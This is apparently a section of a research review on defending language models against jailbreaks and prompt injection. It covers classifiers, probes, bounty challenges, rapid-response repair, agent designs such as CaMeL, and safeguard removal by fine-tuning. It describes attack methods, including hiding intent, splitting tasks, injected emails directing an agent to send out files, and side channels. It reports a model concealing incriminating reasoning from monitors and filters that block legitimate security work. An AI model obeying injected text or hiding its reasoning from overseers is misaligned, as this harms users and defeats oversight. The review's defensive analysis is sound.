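More reasoning did little against an attacker who could reword harmful requests freely. The attacker usually removed any sign of bad intent, which left a question that the model's rules might allow it to answer. Zaremba and colleagues see this as a gap between the rules and the grader's idea of harm. More reasoning can't lead a model to the right answer if the rules don't settle the case. They also found attacks that make a model reason less, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers could look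 for these attacks by flagging unusually short reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same pattern in 12 open-weight models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, Alibaba's QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. This helps reconcile the favourable results with those of Ri and colleagues, who tested only decisions about harmful and harmless requests. Extra reasoning seems to help most when the model has a clear instruction to check against, as it does in a prompt injection.

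Longer reasoning can do harm if the attacker can read it. Each token adds to the risk, just as each attempt adds to an attacker's chance of success. If each token has a 0.01% chance of revealing something secret, the chance of a leak is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues checked models' reasoning for signs of injected instructions. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases with such signs rose from about 10% to over 80% as the reasoning grew longer. An injected instruction that a model considers and then rejects may do no damage, but a password that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because some models use tools while they reason and could take a harmful action before they answer.

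Reasoning time also doesn't replace training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, for instance from training on attacks.

### Could training alone be enough?

Training alone would be enough only if resistance carried over from the attacks in the training data to attacks nobody has invented yet. Resistance would also have to extend from rules a program can check to harms people disagree about, and hold against an attacker who can study the finished model for months.

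There is good evidence that training on simple rules can improve behaviour on quite different problems. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training tasks because no program could grade them reliably. Yet with a written safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe replies to sensitive requests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model remained about as helpful. It also resisted 100% of attacks in one of OpenAI's own prompt injection tests, up from 44%.

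The evidence is weaker for attackers who adapt, because the 100% result comes from a static test. The human attackers did adapt, but they worked on the same types of task that the model had trained on, so their results provide little evidence about unfamiliar tasks. They also succeeded on about one task in nine, although only 0.4% of their individual attempts worked. Even at that rate, an injection emailed to 100,000 assistants would hijack about 400 of them.

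Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker against the finished model, keeping the model's parameters fixed. The attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. A developer could respond with another round of training, but a released model would face new attacks until that round was finished. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did well on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but outsiders tested whole systems, with filters as well as trained models, so the results don't show how well training works on its own. Timm and colleagues recommend a stronger instruction hierarchy as one layer of defense among several. Anyone who can download a model's parameters can also train the model to stop refusing requests.

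Guo and colleagues added a second layer of defense, a monitor that checks each reply for broken rules. On fixed tests, the monitor seemed hardly worth adding, because the trained model already resisted most of the attacks and the monitor made the model less useful. But against people who could adapt their attacks, it cut the attack success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%, and it also slowed the trained attacker's progress.

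## Filters and monitors around the model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can check the input, the model's internal states, the output, and the account behind the request. It can change any of these checks without retraining the model. Together with the model's training, these checks provide defence in depth.

### From the request to the account

An input filter checks a request before the model replies. It can stop an obvious attack early, but it can't check the answer, and a request that looks harmless sometimes produces a harmful answer.

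The next layer monitors the model while it runs. The model computes long lists of numbers for each token, and a small classifier called a probe can check them for patterns that usually accompany harmful text. Timm and colleagues say such probes are often harder to bypass than text filters because they use the same computation that produces the answer.

Developers of reasoning models can also check the written reasoning. If an attacker asks for an encoded answer, the reasoning may still be in plain language, since it doesn't have to follow the user's instructions about style. This check may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model controls its reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

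An output filter checks the model's reply, often token by token, so that the system can stop it partway through. It works even when the request looked harmless, but it can fail if the reply itself is disguised.

Account-level detection covers multiple conversations, because someone can split a dangerous project into steps that each seem acceptable. At OpenAI, accounts that pass a risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. The company can then monitor the account more closely, restrict what it can do, have the model refuse more of its borderline requests, or ban it. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their own customers' requests, so OpenAI can act against one customer without cutting off the whole business.

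### What extra layers add

Suppose a system has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is:

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand*

Now suppose the layers share a weakness. Perhaps all three handle some rare language badly, and 5% of attacks use it and always get through. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the rest. The share that gets past all three is now:

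*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05, or one in 20*

That is 50 times worse, although each layer is as good as before. A fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference. An adaptive attacker who found the weakness would use it every time and nearly always succeed.

OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Hiding which layer blocked a request also helps, because an attacker who knew this could work on the layers one at a time.

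False refusals also accumulate. If each of three layers independently blocks 1% of legitimate requests, together they block about 3%. Developers can limit this by using a low-compute first layer that passes suspicious cases to a better one instead of blocking them itself.

### Turning written rules into a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built an input filter and an output filter from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what the filters should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include explaining school chemistry.

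The researchers turned the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Software and other models varied these examples by translating them, rewording them and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model wrote new attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The researchers added harmless requests from outside contractors, to discourage the filters from blocking too much.

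The company then trained language models on the generated data to act as filters. At each token, the output filter estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. To cover a new danger, the company can rewrite the rules and generate new data without collecting real examples.

In the automated test, the researchers tried filters for chemical weapons content against jailbreaks, including types missing from the training data. The filters cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to less than 5%. The researchers had also used their collection of jailbreaks to set the filters' thresholds, which may have made them look slightly more effective than they are.

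The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

### People against the prototype

Before that, Sharma and colleagues had invited people to attack an earlier prototype. About 183 took an active part, and the researchers estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers told them how the system was built and, for most of the programme, which answers had passed.

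None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine contained answers that detailed to more than six questions. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five, and nobody got answers to more than six by combining several jailbreaks.

Many of the best results came from exploiting the grader rather than the filters. Some participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that happened to include enough of the right information. One apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged a reply.

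The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product. The later version was much more usable, but these participants never attacked it.

The researchers replayed a sample of the participants' prompts and measured the attack success rate as each layer was added. The rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% for one with it. Adding the input filter reduced it to 2%, and adding the output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%, so most of the protection came from outside the model. The rates were low even without the filters, probably because participants had already changed the questions to suit them.

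Anthropic held a public jailbreaking challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which participants tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part and spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

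The conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. They learned from an automatic grader when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in a real product it could have updated them and investigated suspicious users.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected that a jailbreak that got answers to only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable help with nearly every step of a weapons project. If each of ten steps has a 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation, but stress that they mean it only as an illustration. This reasoning is less reassuring about an expert who is stuck on one step and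 might need only one good answer.

### Judging the whole exchange

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in this design. Some attacks spread a harmful request so thinly through harmless text that the input filter missed it. Others made the model give a reply that looked harmless unless read alongside the request. The two filters worked separately, so neither could assess the request and reply together.

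Anthropic therefore replaced them with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply alongside the request as the model writes the reply. The exchange classifier was harder to beat but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, the researchers added a smaller classifier that screened traffic first and passed about 10% of it to the larger one.

The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe gives each of the model's internal numbers a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

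*probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)*

Here a is the list of internal numbers at one token, w is the list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. The model has to compute a anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

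A probe that scored every token separately would raise many false alarms, so the researchers trained it on averages over 16 tokens. If one token scores 10, which alone would mean near-certain harm, and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.25, which gives a probability of harm of only 22%. Training also put most weight on the tokens to which the probe gave the highest probability of harm, because a harmful reply may begin with harmless words.

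If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier checks the exchange and the system combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. This works well partly because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On attacks written by people, the scores of two separate classifiers agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with those of a separate classifier. Adding a probe therefore helps more than adding another text classifier of the same kind.

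The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
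| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in cost. The newest design adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the older design added about 24%, as the 2025 filters did. Its refusal rate is also low, but most of the fall from the 0.38% of 2025 came before these changes, since the researchers' own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. They measured the newest design's rate during December 2025 by running it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything.

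The evidence on robustness is promising but weaker than it looks. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest design and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find and did not get the model to answer all eight questions. If that design were as easy to break as the oldest, testers would on average have found three or four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none. The rounds of testing also used different questions, rewards and protected models.

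Attackers' skill matters too. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Automated attacks have also got past classifiers on released products.

### How developers use layers now

According to Timm and colleagues, Anthropic began using these classifiers in a product with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced its layered safeguards with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. They believe the most robust systems they tested reflect more than a year of repeated improvement since then.

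OpenAI's design also has a first stage that uses little compute and a second that uses more, but the first stage looks for a topic, such as biology, rather than specifically for jailbreaks. It can flag a lot of innocent biology because a flag only leads to a closer check. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the second stage is a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to classify replies by category of risk and block the worst ones. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, a similar model that it has made public.

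OpenAI has also added probes for higher-risk uses. If a probe suggests that Astra is about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to continue. The company trains new probes for each model because the patterns in the models' internal numbers differ.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from refusing more readily, rather than from better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

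Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that both got the model to give forbidden help and left it able to do the work. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with software exploits, and the company says it has added protections against them. Its testers had an advantage over real attackers because they could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

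Anthropic has gone further in separating safeguards from the model. In June 2026 it released the same new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and computer security, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks those extra safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, another model answers it.

Google (2026) lists safety filters and conditional system prompts as extra layers of protection outside its models. Google DeepMind says its safety reports include its plans for reducing risk. Filters can still leave some dangers uncovered. In FAR.AI's test, Gemini's filters did not cover explosives.

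### Repairing a filter from a few examples

No filter stops every jailbreak, so some researchers study how fast a developer can repair a filter that fails. In an approach called rapid response, the developer watches for new jailbreaks, collects a few examples and retrains the filter to block similar ones.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six families of jailbreak on three models. For each family, they gave a language model one successful example and had it make 1,000 attempts at writing similar attacks on other forbidden subjects. They then retrained an input filter on these attacks and harmless requests, and adjusted its threshold to keep refusals near their original level.

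On average, the retrained filter cut the success rate of attacks like the examples by 99.6%, and that of altered versions it had not seen by 93.6%. An attack that had worked half the time would now work about 0.2% of the time, or about 3% if someone had altered it. When the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone, without the generated attacks, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

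The researchers had chosen the altered versions in advance, so nobody studied the repaired filter and tried to beat it. They acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might find ways to exploit it. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a jailbroken reply after sending it. If an attacker uses a new jailbreak that the monitors miss, the developer has no example to learn from.

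### Should speed of repair count as robustness?

A simple calculation shows why a developer might want it to. Suppose one attacker looks for jailbreaks continually and starts again after each repair:

*share of time the system is open = repair time ÷ (search time + repair time)*

If an attacker needs 30 days to find a jailbreak and the developer fixes it in two, the system is vulnerable about 6% of the time. The share is the same if finding a jailbreak takes 300 days and fixing it takes 20. By this measure, a developer who can't make jailbreaks harder to find can do just as well by fixing them sooner.

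But the two systems carry different risks. The first is worse if a single answer can do serious damage, because it gives the attacker a working jailbreak ten times as often. If the attacker needs to work with the model for two weeks, the second is worse, since it stays vulnerable for 20 days at a time. Peng and colleagues similarly say that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where misuse takes a long series of exchanges.

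Repair also works well against people who copy a jailbreak from a forum, since the copy soon stops working, but much less well against the person who found it, who may already have what they wanted. Repair time is therefore worth measuring, from an attacker's first use of a jailbreak to the moment it stops working, but developers should report it separately from the effort needed to find one. If the two were combined, a company could call a system robust because it repairs jailbreaks quickly, even if anyone could break it in ten minutes.

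### Blocked work, privacy and secrecy

Even when the overall refusal rate is low, a few people may be refused often. If one request in 100 concerns biology or chemistry, and all the refusals fall on those requests, a rate of 0.05% across all traffic is 5% within those subjects. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

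Anthropic says the computer security classifiers on Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, will keep blocking some harmless work because the company wants a wide safety margin. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but are still more likely to intervene than those on Claude Opus 5.

Safeguards can block much of what defenders legitimately do in some kinds of security work. For example, defenders sometimes write a small program that exploits a software flaw, to show that the flaw is real and decide what to fix first. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% with the access given to organisations in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders.

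Vetting is reasonable for a hospital or security company, but it does less for a student or independent researcher who can't easily prove a legitimate purpose. It also makes approved accounts worth stealing, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted users among the threats it plans for.

The privacy objection applies to some layers more than others. A filter or probe can check a message as it passes through without storing it. Account-level detection needs a record of each person's requests, which a human sometimes reads. Rapid response needs saved examples of successful attacks. A company that promises to store nothing therefore loses some of its ability to detect slow or repeated misuse.

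OpenAI's monitor for agents that act outside their instructions has the same problem. If requests arrive unlinked, it can still raise an alert about each one, but it can't reconstruct the whole task or automatically pause the conversation. Training data is less of an obstacle, because Sharma and colleagues used synthetic examples and harmless requests from contractors instead of customers' conversations.

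Developers also keep much of their work secret. Sharma and colleagues leave out some details of their filters to make them harder to attack, and OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a list of known gaps would mainly help attackers. But by Kerckhoffs's rule, a filter shouldn't depend on secrecy. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating a company's tests or checking whether its layers of defense share a weakness.

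Secrecy about a safeguard does the most damage when users can't tell that it is acting. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic announced with Fable 5 that in a narrow set of cases it would make the model less useful for developing advanced AI, without telling the user. It dropped the plan within 48 hours after heavy criticism. Under the plan, an outside tester who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model lacked the ability or a hidden safeguard had interfered.

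Developers can give trusted outsiders more access without publishing everything. Sharma and colleagues described their system's design to the people attacking it, and OpenAI told its four outside companies which stage had blocked each attempt. FAR.AI published an edited version of its leaderboard report and offers the full one to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. These arrangements allow serious testing, but the developer usually chooses the testers, and the public still has to trust the testers' conclusions.

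## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Priya, an accountant, asks her AI assistant to summarise the morning's emails. The assistant can read her inbox, open her client files and send mail. In one email, a stranger tells the assistant to forward the client files to an outside address. A filter that looks for dangerous knowledge would not flag this, because Priya sends files to people every day.

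Training and filters can make the assistant less likely to obey, but the stranger can keep sending emails. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred.

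Agents therefore need a security goal that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) defines this goal as making it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a consequential action once the agent has taken it in. Even if the model mistakes the stranger's paragraph for Priya's own request, the client files must stay where they are.

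Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to a security model that K. J. Biba published in 1977. Under Biba's rules, a program that reads untrusted data drops to that data's level of trust and can no longer change anything at a higher level.

### Marking the email and repeating the request

Two defences that are easy to add are meant to help the model tell Priya's words from the stranger's. The first is spotlighting, in which software marks all untrusted text and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text, datamarking puts a symbol between the words, and encoding converts the text into a code that a capable model can read.

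When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised documents, delimiting cut the attack success rate from about 60% to about 30%. Datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding to zero, but encoding also made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. This was a static test with 1,000 documents, all containing variations on one simple attack. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the system prompt can easily get round it.

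Google tried spotlighting on email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. It worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attacker's trigger phrases, so its success depended on the attack's wording.

The second defence is sandwiching. The software repeats Priya's request after every tool result, so that her request is the last thing the model reads.

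Both methods leave the decision to the model. Priya's assistant still has the tools to open and send her files, and it will use them if the stranger's paragraph is persuasive enough. The same is true of models trained with StruQ or SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues' search attacker beat the two prompt-based defences, spotlighting and sandwiching, more than 95% of the time.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

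Researchers usually compare defences for agents on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces. The agent works in an office with email, calendar and cloud storage, in a Slack workspace, at a travel agency or at a bank. The first version combines 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, with attackers' goals to make 629 security test cases. Each attack is text injected where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email.

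When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks what has changed, such as whether money has left the account. This avoids using an AI grader, which the injected text might also manipulate. The benchmark reports three figures:

- the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks
- the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task despite an attack, with no harmful side effects
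- the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met

In the original tests on GPT-4o, about 28% of attacks succeeded when the agent used sandwiching, compared with roughly half when it had no defence. The agent also completed 86% of ordinary tasks with sandwiching, compared with 69% without it, perhaps because the repetition kept it focused on the task.

A simple tool filter did better and cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. Before the model reads anything untrusted, it chooses the tools it needs, and the software switches off the rest. For Priya's summary, it would choose only the tool that reads email, so the assistant couldn't forward anything. But if she also wanted the summary sent to a colleague, the sending tool would stay on and the stranger could exploit it. In 17% of the test cases, the tools the user's task required were also enough for the attack.

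### Permissions, sandboxes and approval

The tool filter applies the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. A developer can apply this principle more strictly by fixing the permissions in advance. If Priya's assistant only summarises email, it needs permission only to read the inbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving an agent no more access than its user has, and preferably much less.

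Sandboxing runs an agent's actions in an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. It is especially useful for agents that write and run code, since a harmful program can't reach the rest of the company's systems. It protects Priya less if her client files and a working mail connection are both inside the sandbox.

With user confirmation, Priya would see the recipient and attachments before any email was sent. She would probably notice an unknown address on a computer screen, but might miss it if the assistant read the details aloud through her phone. An attacker can also hide data in an email using invisible characters. People who get many confirmation requests grow tired of checking them, and some approve harmful ones.

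Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think every agent should use these precautions as far as possible, but they don't expect the precautions to be enough for an agent that needs to both read strangers' text and act.

### Six design patterns

They describe six patterns that limit how untrusted text can affect such an agent's actions. The table shows how each one applies to Priya's inbox.

| Pattern | How it works | What the stranger could still do |
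|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the model can't write a summary either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any email | Distort the summary, or the contents of an email that is already in the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each email and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about the stranger's own email |
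| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads the emails and has no tools | Tamper with the text that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and uses other models to read text | Tamper with data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its final reply | Much the same as before, because this pattern deals with attacks in the user's own message |

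Willison (2023) proposed the dual LLM pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The planning model refers to the second model's output by a name, such as "summary 1", without receiving the text. Ordinary software fills in the text when a tool needs it.

This pattern doesn't stop an attacker from changing the information that the plan uses. Suppose Priya wants the summary sent to her colleague Tom, whose address is somewhere in the emails. The second model has to find the address, and the stranger's text could make it return the stranger's address instead. The assistant would then follow its plan exactly and send the summary to the stranger.

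### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL is a system from Google DeepMind that closes this gap. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. According to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, it was the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. With Priya's request to summarise the emails and send the result to Tom, it would work like this:

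1. A planning model reads Priya's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the emails, gets a summary, finds Tom's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When a step involves reading an email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model must return its answer in a set format, such as an email address.
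4. The interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities. Anything worked out from an email inherits the email's label, so the address counts as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a written policy. One rule might allow the assistant to send mail only to trusted recipients. If the address isn't on Priya's trusted list, the system asks her to approve it.

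If Priya had asked only for a summary, the program would contain no step that opens a client file or sends anything. The stranger's paragraph could not add one, because the planning model never reads it. In the version with Tom, the program does include a sending step, but a substituted address would carry an untrusted label, so the system would stop.

The quarantined model's task is easier than the planner's, so it can be small enough to run on Priya's computer. The company that supplies the planning model would then never see her emails.

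### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a tool call to the program, and that labelled data cannot go directly to a tool if the policy forbids it. These guarantees hold even if the models are manipulated, provided that the user's request is trustworthy, the labels are correct, the policy is sound and the interpreter works properly.

Those conditions can fail in ordinary ways. If Priya pastes a stranger's text into her request, the system treats that text as hers. She or her employer has to write the policy and keep it up to date, and a careless rule could let the files out. She may also approve a bad address because she is tired. Willison points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

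CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that the summary is true. The stranger could get the quarantined model to leave out an urgent email, or to add a false warning that Priya should ring her bank on a number the stranger controls. CaMeL's designers state that they don't aim to prevent this kind of harm.

Information can also leak indirectly, through side channels. For example, if a program stops with an error only when a certain client appears in the files, anyone who sees it stop learns that the client is in them. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system.

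*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that most systems of this type allow at least one bit to leak per run, the equivalent of one yes-or-no answer. That is usually harmless, but 20 answers are enough to identify a six-digit security code. Some methods therefore measure how much information leaks, not only whether any does, as *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes.

### Results and costs

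With OpenAI's o3 as the model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the same agent without a defence. No attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive.

These results come from a static test. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) put ten defences through a harder test, in which a language model rewrote each injection up to six times, learning only whether it had worked. One filter had stopped every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks got past it. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, although it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

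Two other designs lost less, at most seven points each. Progent checks each tool call against a set of rules that a language model writes for the task, and ROPE allows a sensitive value only if it can be traced to the user. Against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacker succeeded 7.7% of the time.

Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test of Progent with a small open-weight model. Ordinary attacks succeeded 26% of the time without Progent and 4% with it, and an adaptive attack aimed at Progent's rule-writing model succeeded 3% of the time. But the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%. The researchers work for a company that sells this kind of protection. They tried only one adaptive attack and acknowledge that it may have been weak.

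### Do useful agents need more freedom?

CaMeL works best when the planning model can foresee every step. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that it often can't in real work, and that AgentDojo hides this problem because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 new tasks that all require such a change. Each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions will fail.

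The table shows their results against a standard static attack. All the agents run on GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Sandwiching | 63% | 31% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 28% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55% | 9% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks on any of the four models in the main test. DRIFT did better because it plans in advance but has a second model judge whether a departure from the plan is acceptable. Meta SecAlign looks like the best compromise here, but the attack was static, and the adaptive attacker in Nasr and colleagues' tests nearly always beat this defense.

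CaMeL's score of zero probably overstates the problem. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need replanning, and they told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, even though asking is one way to handle an unexpected step safely. If a quarter of an office's requests needed replanning, and CaMeL failed all of those but did as well on the rest as it did on AgentDojo, it would complete about 58% of all requests.

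Still, the objection holds for some requests. Suppose Priya says, "Deal with whatever my emails ask for." Her instruction covers both Tom's request for a meeting and the stranger's request for the files, so the assistant needs to know whom she trusts with what. Attacks also succeed most often on requests like this. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, and at most 64% when the user specified the action. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like Priya's the deepest open problem for this approach.

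But an agent that needs freedom to act doesn't necessarily need access to everything. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication a "lethal trifecta" for agents. Priya could let one assistant handle meeting requests freely without access to client files, and use a second, with a fixed plan and strict labels, to work with the files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise recommend building agents for particular jobs, because they doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent with current models. They think an email assistant should rarely need to let untrusted text decide its actions, which is reasonable for summaries and replies but less so for an inbox full of requests.

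Researchers are also trying to make fixed plans more flexible. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes the whole program before it receives any input from the screen, with branches for what might appear there. An attacker who controls part of the screen might still influence which branch the agent takes, but could not add a new one. *CaMeLoT* (2026) combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal way of writing rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs.

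Limiting what a deceived agent can do is harder when it works with other agents. Narisetty and colleagues treat messages from other agents as untrusted, along with anything an agent has stored in memory from earlier sessions. Under this rule, a stranger who hijacked Tom's assistant could not use it to give orders to Priya's. But the rule would also stop Tom's assistant from arranging a meeting with Priya's unless she approved it or had written a policy that allowed it.

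## Open-weight models and poisoned training data

CaMeL's interpreter and Anthropic's classifiers are separate programs that run alongside a model. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, anyone can run the model without those programs. The developer also can't ban suspicious users, because they no longer need an account. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) still see value in publishing filters with a model, although any user can switch them off.

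The developer also can't recall the model once it has been released. In April 2025, after outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

### Measuring the effort of retraining

The only protection left is whatever the model learned in training, and an attacker can change that through fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model. At each step, software runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly. Counting the prompts an attacker has to try is therefore not enough, because someone who retrains the model once may never need a jailbreak. Researchers instead measure how much fine-tuning it takes to bring the dangerous behaviour back. In money, that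 is roughly:

*cost of removing a safeguard = cost of training data + (price per step × number of steps) + cost of expertise*

Only the first attacker has to alter the model, since others can download the altered copy. Casper and colleagues say that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

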